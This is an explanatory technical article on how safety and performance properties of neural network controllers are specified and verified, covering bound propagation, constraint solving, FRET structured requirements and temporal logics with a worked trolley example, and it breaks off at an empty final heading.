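# Specification languages for safety and performance properties of neural network controllers

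## Controllers, properties and verifiers

A neural network controller is a neural network that maps measurements of a physical system to control actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers train the network instead of writing down a control law, and nobody can tell from its many weights how it will act across a whole range of situations. A specification language is a formal notation for stating which outputs the controller may give, for which inputs and at which times. A verifier is a program that takes such a statement and the network, and tries either to prove that the statement holds in every case it covers or to find a case where it doesn't.

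According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), the first work on neural network verification dealt with controllers for autonomous systems, and questions such as whether a classifier withstands small changes to its input came later.

### The network and the plant

Most of these networks are feedforward, meaning that their inputs pass through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

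Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) flew a controller of this general type on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. Once a second, the network reads 39 numbers scaled to between −1 and 1, including the pointing error and the current wheel speeds. It outputs three torque commands for the reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn the satellite in the opposite direction when they accelerate. The controlled system, which control engineers call the plant, is the satellite with its inertia and wheels. Each command changes the satellite's rotation, a gyroscope measures the change, and the measurement becomes part of the next input, so the network and the plant form a closed loop.

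Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the control action. The controller is a function that computes u from the plant's measured output and a reference signal. Substituting the controller into the plant equation eliminates u, so the starting state and the reference signal determine the whole run. Real plants move continuously while the network computes only at intervals, and for that case Xiang and Johnson hold the action constant between sampling instants.

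A controller small enough for hand calculation will serve as the running example. It has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1].

Its plant is x' = x − 0.5u, where x' is the state one step later. For x between −1 and 0 the second neuron outputs zero, so u = x + 1, which runs from 0 up to 1. For x between 0 and 1 both neurons are active and u = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true output range is therefore exactly [0, 1]. A run that starts at x = 1 goes as follows:

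| Step | State x | Action u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.875 | 0.125 |

When x ≤ 0, the update satisfies x' + 1 = 0.5(x + 1), so the gap between the state and −1 halves at every step. The state therefore approaches −1 without passing it.

### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

A single-network property has the form "for every x in X, f(x) is in A", where f is the network, X is the input set and A is the permitted output set. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) bases its survey of verification methods on this form and does not cover closed loops. For the small controller, with X = [−1, 1] and A = [0, 1], the property is "u is in [0, 1]", which the calculation above shows to be true.

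ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements of the own aircraft and an intruder and choose among five advisories, one of which is "clear of conflict". Property 3, as Cordeiro and colleagues paraphrase it, forbids that advisory when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft. Formally, the property consists of five intervals for the measurements and one constraint on the outputs. It does not describe how either aircraft moves, so proving it does not show that the two stay apart.

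A closed-loop property constrains the states of the plant over time. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write the next state as x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)δ, where F describes how the plant moves without control, B how the control action affects it, ε a disturbance and δ the length of a time step. (The small system has F = 0, B = −0.5, ε = 0 and δ = 1.) Their avoid property requires that no run enters an unsafe state within a fixed horizon, and their reach property requires that every run reaches a goal set within that horizon.

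Avoiding is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. Reaching is a performance property, since a controller that avoids all danger may still fail to do its job. Formal languages express "never" and "at some step" with temporal operators. For the small system, "x never leaves [−1, 1]" is a safety property and "x falls to −0.5 or below within three steps" is a performance property. InnoCube's original mission also had a closed-loop requirement, which no single torque command could meet or violate by itself. For laser ranging, the satellite had to point its reflector at a ground station to within 17 degrees throughout a pass.

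Neither type of property implies the other. If the actuator of the small system is wired backwards, the plant becomes x' = x + 0.5u. The network is unchanged and "u is in [0, 1]" remains true, but a run from x = 1 now goes 1, 1.5, 2 and grows without limit. Conversely, a network may give a forbidden output on inputs that the closed loop never produces, and this does not affect the loop's behaviour.

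The research community runs separate annual competitions for tools that check neural networks alone and tools that check networks in a loop with a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the first kind, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the second.

### Why testing cannot establish a property

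One bad input refutes a property of the form "for every x in X", but testing cannot prove the property, because X contains infinitely many points and a violation may lie between the tested ones.

The claim that the small controller always outputs at least 0.001 is false, but it fails only for x below −0.999, which is one two-thousandth of the input set. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has about a 61% chance of missing every violation. The small controller has only one input, while the InnoCube network has 39. Testing just the combinations of lowest and highest values for that network would take 2³⁹ evaluations, roughly 550 billion, and would leave the interior of the input set untested.

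Better searches help, but failing to find a violation still doesn't prove that there is none. Projected gradient descent, for instance, follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation instead of guessing inputs. The benchmark *SoundnessBench* (2024) consists of networks trained to hide counterexamples, meaning concrete inputs for which the property fails, from this kind of search. Strong attacks miss these counterexamples, so a tool that treated a failed search as a proof would wrongly report that the property holds.

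### How verifiers work

The simplest verifier propagates bounds through the layers. For the small controller, it starts from x in [−1, 1]. Then x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. The second neuron receives a value in [−1, 1] and outputs one in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second output from the first gives at least 0 − 1 and at most 2 − 0, so plain interval arithmetic yields u in [−1, 2].

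These bounds are correct but much too wide. For u to equal 2, the first neuron would have to output 2, which requires x = 1, and the second would have to output 0, which requires x ≤ 0, so no input can produce it. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent although they read the same x. This is called the dependency problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the function 2x − x on [0, 1], which has the same true range of [0, 1] and the same computed range of [−1, 2].

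The interval [−1, 2] is an over-approximation, a computed set that contains the true set and may be larger. If an over-approximation fits inside the permitted set, the true output range does too, and the property holds. Xiang and Johnson prove a similar lemma that a closed-loop system is safe if an over-approximation of its reachable states contains no unsafe states. A property can also hold when the over-approximation does not fit inside the permitted set. Here, [−1, 2] does not fit inside [0, 1], but "u is in [0, 1]" is still true. Plain interval arithmetic cannot determine whether the property holds, so the verdict should be "unknown".

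One remedy is to split the input set. On [−1, 0] the first neuron outputs a value in [0, 1] and the second outputs 0, so interval arithmetic gives u in [0, 1], which proves u ≤ 1 on this half. On [0, 1] it gives [1, 2] minus [0, 1], which is [0, 2] and still too loose. Splitting this half further tightens the bound. A piece of width w yields [1 − w, 1 + w], so a hundred equal pieces prove u ≤ 1.01, but no finite number proves u ≤ 1. Wang and colleagues prove that repeated bisection shrinks the overestimate to any desired precision in finitely many steps. That is enough when a property holds with some slack, but here the output reaches the limit exactly.

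The other remedy is to carry linear expressions through the network instead of numbers. On [0, 1], the first neuron outputs x + 1 and the second outputs x, so the difference is 1. On [−1, 0], the second neuron outputs 0, so the difference is x + 1, which lies in [0, 1]. Together, splitting at x = 0 and tracking expressions prove the property.

Wang and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, a five-neuron network that computes a drone's steering angle from an intruder's distance, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach, between 1 and 5. The steering angle must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give [0, 22], which is too wide to show whether the property holds. However, the expressions in the two hidden neurons combine to "distance plus twice the angle", whose range is [6, 16], so the property holds.

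The property can also be proved without the split. On the whole of [−1, 1], the second neuron of the small controller has a kink, so no single linear expression describes it. ReluVal, the tool by Wang and colleagues, falls back on numerical bounds at such a neuron and again gets [−1, 2]. Later methods enclose the kink between two straight lines. The line (x + 1)/2 lies above ReLU(x), which gives u ≥ (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(x). With α = 0, the upper bound on u is x + 1, which reaches 2, and the proof fails. With α = 1, the upper bound is x + 1 − x = 1, and a single pass proves the property. Current tools tune such slopes automatically by gradient methods, as Akinwande and colleagues explain. Larger networks have many kinks, and the lines usually leave some looseness in the bounds that only splitting removes.

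Constraint solving instead searches for a violation, meaning an x in [−1, 1] with u < 0 or u > 1. The solver replaces each ReLU by its two linear cases. If x ≤ 0, then u = x + 1, so u > 1 would need x > 0 and u < 0 would need x < −1. If x ≥ 0, then u = 1. Neither case has a solution (solvers report this as "unsat"), so no violation exists. The method is exact but can be slow. Every ReLU whose input can take either sign doubles the number of possible cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the worst case is near 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical solvers rule out most combinations early, but even simple properties of such networks lead to NP-complete problems, for which no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

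A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it decides every property, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the small controller shows, while exact case analysis is sound and complete. Sampling is unsound. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, estimates a network's output range from sampled and optimised points, so its estimate can be smaller than the true range. Its developer describes the resulting positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Soundness matters more than completeness for a controller, because an undecided property causes delay, while a wrongly certified one may lead to the loss of the vehicle.

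The strongest current tools combine the methods in a scheme called branch-and-bound. They compute linear bounds, and if these are too loose, they split the problem, either by dividing the input set or by fixing one ReLU to one of its two cases, and then bound each part again. This restores completeness without visiting every case. Results reported by Ladner and colleagues suggest how much splitting contributes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch-and-bound on graphics processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. On the 3,373 problems of the main track, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and SuperSimple found 1,007, but α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties while SuperSimple proved only 544. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, which explains some of the difference but probably not most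 of it, because a tool that never splits cannot prove a property when its bounds are too loose.

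## Turning a requirement into input sets and permitted outputs

Verifiers work with sets and inequalities, but requirements usually begin as English sentences. Suppose the small controller drives a trolley along a four-metre track towards a dock, and the requirement is "The trolley shall move slowly when it is close to the dock". Before a verifier can check this, an engineer has to decide which quantities the words refer to, what numbers "slowly" and "close" stand for, and how to convert those numbers to the network's scale.

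The network's input x is a scaled position. If p is the distance to the dock in metres, then x = (p − 2)/2, so the dock is at x = −1 and the far end of the track at x = 1. With one step per second, the plant equation x' = x − 0.5u becomes p' = p − u, which makes u the speed towards the dock in metres per second. The engineer decides that "close" means p ≤ 0.5 and that "slowly" means a speed between 0 and 0.25. In the network's scale, the property is

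for every x in [−1, −0.75], u is in [0, 0.25].

On this interval u = x + 1, so the property holds, with nothing to spare at x = −0.75.

Scaling errors can produce a false alarm or a worthless proof. An engineer who forgets the conversion and enters [0, 0.5] for x checks the middle of the track, where u = 1, and gets a violation unrelated to docking. For the requirement "at least 0.5 metres per second when the trolley is more than two metres away", the correct input set is [0, 1]. If the engineer enters the distances [2, 4] instead, the network still outputs 1 and the property holds, but the proof covers positions six to ten metres from the dock, and the track is only four metres long.

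The network also receives the measured distance, while the requirement concerns the true distance. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, a trolley at 0.5 metres may appear to be at 0.55, so the input set has to grow to [−1.025, −0.725]. At the upper end of this set, u = 0.275 and the property fails.

Real projects need many such decisions. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalises 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. These requirements concern the whole robot, not a neural network, but the translation problems are the same. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five clock ticks in another. A "high level of accuracy" in collision detection became a probability of at least 0.9, which still allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. The numbers came from a domain expert's experience with laboratory experiments,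 and no tool could have supplied them. Clarifying the ambiguous requirements took about ten hours of discussion with this expert.

The number of requirements also changed. One entry required the robot to track the user, warn the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, and the team split it into three. Other requirements came from different hazards but led to the same formula, and merging them left 117 distinct requirements. Merging sometimes lost information. For example, "listen for speech while giving audio feedback" and "stop the audio feedback when the user speaks" became one formula, although they describe different behaviors.

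### What "safety" and "performance" mean

People use these words in at least three ways, and the same requirement can count as safety in one and performance in another.

When only the network is considered, safety means that it gives no unsafe action, and performance means that its actions lie in a required band. Near the dock, u ≤ 0.25 is a safety requirement because it prevents a hard impact. Far from the dock, u ≥ 0.5 is a performance requirement because a slow trolley wastes time but harms nobody. Both have the form "u is in A", so a verifier treats them identically.

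Control engineers judge performance by how the closed loop moves. Overshoot is the distance by which the state passes its target, settling time is the time until the state enters a band around the target and stays there, and tracking error is the difference between the state and its reference at a given moment. A trolley that starts at the far end is 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres from the dock at successive seconds. It never passes the dock, so the overshoot is zero. For a band of 0.2 metres, the settling time is six seconds. If there is a wall behind the dock, zero overshoot is also a safety requirement.

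Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety from liveness for programs that run in parallel. A safety property rules something out, while a liveness property states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the trolley stays below 2 metres per second until it arrives" combines "it never reaches that speed before arriving" with "it eventually arrives".

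No finite recording can refute a pure liveness property. A trolley that has stood still for a year might still reach the dock tomorrow. The small controller violates "the trolley eventually reaches the dock" because near the dock the remaining distance halves at every step and never becomes zero. We can learn this only from the equation, since any finite recording just shows the trolley getting closer.

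Adding a deadline makes reaching a goal a safety property by logical form, although it is still a performance property by purpose. For example, the requirement might be that the trolley comes within 0.1 metres of the dock within five seconds. After five seconds the distance is 0.25 metres, so the six states from second 0 to second 5 are enough to show a violation, whatever happens next. The same argument works for any goal and any deadline of N steps. If a run misses the goal at steps 0 to N, every run with the same first N + 1 states misses the deadline too, so those states are the finite beginning that Alpern and Schneider's definition requires. The deadline also makes the requirement stricter. The trolley comes within 0.1 metres after seven seconds, so it satisfies the version without a deadline but violates the five-second one.

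Larger requirements often mix these types. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter a busy conference room, and visit the break room at least once. A finite log can show a violation only of the conference room requirement.

### Forms of the input set

The simplest input set is a box, which has one interval for each input, as in the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead. A box cannot express a relation between inputs. Suppose a network's inputs are a gap d of 0 to 10 metres and a closing speed v of 0 to 5 metres per second, and the requirement covers only situations with at least two seconds to contact, so d ≥ 2v. These situations form a triangle that fills half of the box. The other half includes d = 0 with v = 5, where the collision is already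 happening and a "violation" would be meaningless. A polytope, a bounded region described by finitely many linear inequalities, can represent this triangle exactly.

Some requirements cover separate regions, such as the last half metre at either end of the track. The input set is then a union, and the property holds if it holds on each piece. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) prove in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* that a ReLU layer maps a union of polytopes to another union of polytopes, because the layer is linear wherever the same neurons are active. In the small controller, the interval [−1, 1] becomes two line segments in the plane of the two neuron outputs, one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and one from (1, 0) to (2, 1). As in exact case analysis, each neuron can double the number of pieces.

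A norm ball contains all inputs within a distance ε of a nominal input x₀. Its shape depends on how one measures distance. If the distance is the largest difference in any single input, the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε. Ordinary Euclidean distance gives a round ball, and adding up the absolute differences gives a diamond-shaped polytope. Norm balls appear mostly in local robustness properties, which for a controller with one output take the form

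for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ.

*Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) lists such a requirement from a NASA project, where the network "shall be robust to small perturbations in the image (pixels)". To formalise it, someone must choose the nominal images, a distance measure, ε and δ. For the small controller with x₀ = −0.5 and ε = 0.1, the output lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the property holds for δ = 0.1 and fails for any smaller δ.

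A local robustness property covers only the neighbourhood of its nominal input x₀. It doesn't check whether the output at x₀ is correct, so that has to be assumed. The physical size of ε depends on how each input is scaled, so ε = 0.1 means 20 centimetres on the trolley's position but could mean ten degrees on another input. Robustness is also not always good in a controller. The docking requirement needs the trolley to slow down as it approaches the dock, and a very small δ would forbid that.

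### Forms of the permitted output set

For a single output the usual condition is an interval. The NASA project, for example, required its network to output an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. Two numbers are enough to check such a condition. Let m and M be the smallest and largest outputs over X, which exist if f is continuous and X is closed and bounded. Then every output lies in [a, b] exactly when a ≤ m and M ≤ b:

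- If every output lies in [a, b], then m and M do too, because they are outputs.
- If a ≤ m and M ≤ b, then a ≤ m ≤ f(x) ≤ M ≤ b for every x in X.

The proof holds whatever the shape of X, even if X is a union of separate pieces. A verifier that has only outer bounds on m and M can use the second half of the proof but not the first, which is why the earlier verdict for [−1, 2] was "unknown".

The argument fails if the permitted set has a gap. Suppose the trolley's motor stalls at commands between 0 and 0.5, so the permitted set is 0 together with [0.5, 1]. The network's smallest and largest outputs, 0 and 1, are both permitted, but at x = −0.75 it commands 0.25, which is in the gap.

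With two outputs, knowing the minimum and maximum of each may not be enough to check a requirement, even if the permitted set has no gap. Suppose a network outputs a throttle and a brake command, and the requirement is throttle + brake ≤ 1. For x in [0, 1], a network that outputs (x, 1 − x) satisfies the requirement because the sum is always 1, while one that outputs (x, x) violates it because the sum reaches 2. Yet every output of both networks ranges over exactly [0, 1]. The verifier can tell the two networks apart by treating the sum as a new output and finding its maximum. This works for any half-space, meaning a condition of the form c·y ≤ d on the output vector y. If the permitted set is a polytope, the verifier needs one maximum for each inequality.

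Networks that choose among advisories output one score per advisory. If the highest score wins, "advisory 1 is chosen" means that y₁ is at least as large as every other score. Together, these inequalities describe an intersection of half-spaces. "Advisory 1 is not chosen" means that at least one other score exceeds y₁, and which one does can vary with the input. With scores (0.4, x, 1 − x) and x in [0, 1], advisory 1 never wins, but neither "y₂ > y₁" nor "y₃ > y₁" holds for every x, so checking each inequality separately would not prove the property. A verifier can instead search for an input at which y₁ is at least as large as all the others, and report that the property holds if there is none. The engineer also has to know whether the highest or lowest score wins, since the ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, which reverses every inequality.

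The same approach works for any requirement that specifies an unsafe set. For example, the unsafe set for "Never press throttle and brake beyond 0.5 at once" is a small square, but the permitted set is an L-shaped region that no single list of linear inequalities can describe.

### Structured English: FRET

Few engineers want to write logic by hand. NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, accepts a restricted form of English and translates it into formulas. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe its seven fields, which are scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are mandatory. The docking requirement could read:

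`in docking_mode whenever distance <= 0.5 Controller shall immediately satisfy speed <= 0.25`

The scope, "in docking_mode", limits the requirement to one mode. The condition is "distance <= 0.5", the component is the controller, the timing is "immediately" and the response is the speed limit. This example leaves out the probability field. Because the condition and the response concern the same moment, the requirement translates directly into a single-network property in which the condition gives the input set and the response gives the permitted output set. The engineer still has to relate "distance" to the scaled input x. If the mode is not an input to the network, the scope becomes an assumption about when the system uses the network.

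Small differences in wording change what a requirement permits. "Whenever" applies at every moment the condition is true, while "upon" applies only at the moment it becomes true. With "upon", the trolley could enter the last half metre at the permitted speed and accelerate one second later. If the engineer omits the timing, FRET assumes "eventually". A trolley that hits the dock at full speed and then stops would satisfy that version, because its speed eventually falls below 0.25. Of the 117 requirements for the dressing robot, four had no explicit timing.

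FRET places the probability field after the condition, so that the probability applies to the response once the condition has occurred. Suppose the probability came first, and aircraft or vehicles intruded on a runway in only 0.5% of runs. The statement "with probability at least 0.99, if there is an intrusion, the detector reports it" would then be true even if the detector never worked, because 99.5% of runs would contain no intrusion.

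FRET can also check whether any implementation could satisfy a set of requirements together. If someone adds "speed ≥ 0.3 whenever distance > 0" to the docking rule, no controller can satisfy both, and it is better to learn this before training one. For the dressing robot, the check found a conflict between a rule to confirm ambiguous commands immediately and two rules to use several input channels before confirming. It also showed that many requirements lacked assumptions about the robot's initial state. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that an industrial partner in an aircraft engine project valued FRET because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements. But FRET cannot check whether 0.25 metres per second is the right limit.

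### Requirements that resist this form

Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023), in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, collected academic and industrial requirements to find out what is particular to learned components. In the 2024 follow-up, Mavridou and colleagues extracted 14 patterns from 770 requirements from missions and industrial case studies. Most of the requirements they collected involve probabilities. A typical pattern requires the software to estimate a parameter to within ±X with Y% confidence. The form "for every x in X, f(x) is in A" cannot express that confidence level. It also cannot express a minimum accuracy on test data, which is an average over a dataset and allows individual errors.

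Sometimes the required probability is recorded separately from the sentence that states the requirement. For TaxiNet, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera, one requirement limits the distance from the centreline and another forbids leaving the runway. Both are worded as absolutes, but separate attributes state that the centreline limit must hold 95% of the time and the runway limit 100% of the time. An engineer who formalised only the sentences would make the centreline requirement much too strict.

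FRET's probability field covers much of this. In their 2025 evaluation, Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of 391 requirements (85%), including all 21 from an aviation case study with learned perception components. Most failures involved timing, such as an event that must occur between 0.5 and 2 time units from now, because FRET's time windows must start at zero. The 85% somewhat overstates FRET's coverage, since the team had excluded requirements that the target logic cannot express at all. Checking the meaning of the 21 aviation requirements took about 30 hours of discussion. The English version of one requires detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", which is literally less than one in a hundred, while the formal version has 0.9999.

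### Deriving specifications from data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tries to replace the manual work with recorded data. The tool trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the input space at thresholds to produce boxes with similar outputs. The permitted output for each box is its most common label or, for numerical outputs, the interval within one standard deviation of the mean. In the experiments, the tool discarded intervals wider than 20% of the full output range.

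None of the four test tasks was a control task. In one, a network predicts a base station's data throughput from the last four values, and human experts had written specifications for comparison, such as "a rising trend continues". Precision is the share of covered data points that obey the specifications, recall measures how much of the data they cover, and F1 combines the two:

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
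|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 89.62 | 38.86 | 54.22 |
| Uniform grid | 77.60 | 99.48 | 87.19 |
| Clustering | 69.64 | 99.85 | 82.05 |
| AutoSpec | 71.89 | 99.97 | 83.63 |

AutoSpec beat the experts because its specifications covered almost everything, but the experts' specifications were right more often. The uniform grid did better than AutoSpec here but could not finish within six hours on the tasks with 78 and 4,096 inputs, where AutoSpec reached F1 scores of 99.98% and 60.36%, respectively. On the throughput task, about 28% of the covered real data violated AutoSpec's specifications, which is hard to accept for specifications meant to hold for every input.

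Jin and colleagues also give each specification a statistical guarantee. With 50,000 data points, a measured accuracy of 97% is supposed to certify a true accuracy of at least 96.45% with 95% confidence. But this measure counts every data point outside the box as correct, so a box that contains 1% of the data and is wrong about all of it still scores 99%. That probably explains why 99.62% of the clustering method's specifications passed the accuracy test on the task with 4,096 inputs, even though their precision was only 38.05%. The proof also assumes that the specification was fixed in advance, although the tool derives it from the same data.

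The main objection to such specifications is that they describe behaviour instead of prescribing it, and better statistics would not change that. Suppose the data come from a driver who always docks the trolley at 0.4 metres per second. The derived specification would require roughly that speed, so a network that imitates the driver would pass and one that respects the 0.25 limit would fail. Jin and colleagues call a specification set a "description" of the data distribution. They point out that experts' specifications also rest on limited experience and can be wrong, and they suggest keeping only specifications that are very likely to be correct. Such a filter removes noise, but it would keep the driver's habit, because every recorded docking fits it. The outermost boxes of the tree also extend indefinitely, so they set requirements for extreme inputs that nobody has recorded.

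Engineers can still find mistakes with derived specifications. Jin and colleagues checked a small network that predicts throughput against specifications derived from its training dataset, and found an input where the network predicted a sharp drop after throughput had been rising steadily. But an engineer can use the derived box as a requirement only after deciding that the recorded behaviour is also the desired behaviour.

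## Stating when the property must hold: always, eventually and until

A property of the form "for every x in X, f(x) is in A" concerns a single evaluation of the network. A requirement such as "the trolley comes within 1.2 metres of the dock within three seconds" concerns a whole run of the closed loop, so its formula must refer to time. Engineers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL) or signal temporal logic (STL) for this. LTL orders events by steps and ignores how long a step takes. STL works with real-valued signals and attaches time limits to its operators.

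### Linear temporal logic

The idea comes from program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to define correctness for operating systems and other programs that run indefinitely. Such a program has no final output to check, and neither does a controller. Pnueli reduced correctness to invariance, where a condition holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation always leads to another sooner or later. Earlier work had expressed these with explicit time variables ("for every time t₁ there is a later time t₂ such that..."), which Pnueli replaced with the operators G (always) and F (eventually). He counted the present as part of the future, so "always" includes now. He set aside how long a response takes, whether ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

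His 1977 system has no operator for "until". Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, used one for properties about which event comes first, and today's LTL derives the other two operators from it. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the usual grammar:

φ ::= true | a | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | ¬φ | ○φ | φ₁ U φ₂

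Here a stands for any statement that is true or false of a single state, such as "x ≤ −0.4". The symbol ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ○ means "at the next step". Each formula is true or false at a given step t of a run:

- a is true at t if the state at step t satisfies it.
- ¬φ is true at t if φ is false there, and φ₁ ∨ φ₂ is true at t if at least one of the two is.
- ○φ is true at t if φ is true at t + 1.
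- φ₁ U φ₂ is true at t if φ₂ is true at some step k ≥ t and φ₁ is true at every step from t to k − 1.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

"Eventually φ", written ◇φ or Fφ, is short for true U φ. Since "true" holds at every step, this requires only that φ holds at some step. "Always φ", written □φ or Gφ, is short for ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

The small controller's run from x = 1 satisfies (u = 1) U (x ≤ −0.4), because x is −0.5 at step 3 and u is 1 at the three steps before that. It violates (x > 0) U (x ≤ −0.4), because x is 0 at step 2.

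The until operator is stricter than the English word because φ₁ U φ₂ requires φ₂ to happen eventually. For example, "The trolley stays below 2 metres per second until it arrives" becomes (u < 2) U (p = 0), where p is the distance to the dock. This formula is false for the small controller because the trolley never quite arrives, even though its speed never exceeds 1. An engineer who only wants the speed limit can write the weaker formula (φ₁ U φ₂) ∨ □φ₁, which doesn't require φ₂ to happen.

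Operators can also be nested. The formula ◇□φ means that φ eventually becomes true and stays true, as when a system settles, while □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring, as on a patrol. The small controller satisfies ◇□(x ≤ −0.9), since its state stays below −0.9 from step 6 on. But Fainekos and Pappas (2009) point out in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that no such formula expresses convergence itself. The engineer therefore has to choose a band and accept any behavior inside it.

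For closed loops with neural network controllers, a common pattern is to reach one region while avoiding another. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, write it for aerial vehicles as

◇(in region 1) ∧ (¬(in region 2) U (in region 1)),

where ∧ means "and". The first half is redundant, since the until operator already guarantees arrival. After the arrival the formula permits anything, so a vehicle could reach region 1 and then fly into region 2. If region 2 is a building, the engineer should write □¬(in region 2) as well. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros leave "always" out of their fragment on purpose, so that a finite flight is enough to satisfy a formula.

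A formula describes one run, but a requirement normally covers every run from a set of starting states. The closed loop satisfies a formula only if all these runs do. A loop can therefore fail both a formula and its negation. For example, with the small controller and starting states in [−1, 1], the loop fails both □(x ≤ 0.5) and its negation, because the run from x = 1 violates the formula and the run from x = 0 satisfies it.

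### Signal temporal logic

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL. Rousseas and Dimarogonas (2026), in *An Operator-based approach to STL*, state its syntax for the trajectory of a controlled system:

φ ::= true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The basic statement μ has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a real-valued function of the state. For "x ≤ 1.2", h(x) is 1.2 − x. The numbers a and b limit when something must happen, counted from the current time t:

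- F[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b.
- G[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at every time between t + a and t + b.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ is true at t if φ₂ is true at some time t₁ between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ is true from t up to t₁.

Eventually and always are defined from until, as in LTL. F[a,b] φ means true U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ means ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. LTL corresponds to the case where every interval is [0, ∞).

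Definitions of until differ on whether φ₁ must be true at the ends of the interval, which can change whether a run satisfies a formula. Rousseas and Dimarogonas require φ₁ to be true at t₁ as well, so φ₁ and φ₂ must both be true at that moment. Under this definition, no run can satisfy "x > −0.4 until x ≤ −0.4". The basic operator of Fainekos and Pappas excludes both ends, so φ₁ needn't be true even at the start. They also define variants for the other conventions. These differences don't affect "always" and "eventually", because their definitions use until only with "true" as φ₁.

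Writing a time limit as a formula also requires choices that English leaves open. In *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2026) use the example of a drone that, once it reaches A, "must reach B within 3–5 seconds". Read literally, this is G[0,T] (A ⇒ F[3,5] B), where ⇒ means "if... then" and T is the length of the mission. A drone that reaches B after two seconds and leaves before three seconds have passed violates the formula. If the customer meant "five seconds at the latest", the inner operator should be F[0,5].

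One example, a car driven by a neural network, joins two conditions in one formula, where v and w mean that the car is in region V or W. The first condition is G[0,6.7] (v ⇒ F[3.5,4.5] w), which means that whenever the car is in V during the first 6.7 seconds, it must be in W at some moment 3.5 to 4.5 seconds later. A car that never enters V satisfies this trivially, so the second condition, F[5.2,5.7] v, requires the car to be in V at some moment between 5.2 and 5.7 seconds. Because the upper limits of nested intervals add, a complete check of the formula may need 6.7 + 4.5 = 11.2 seconds of the run.

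### The margin

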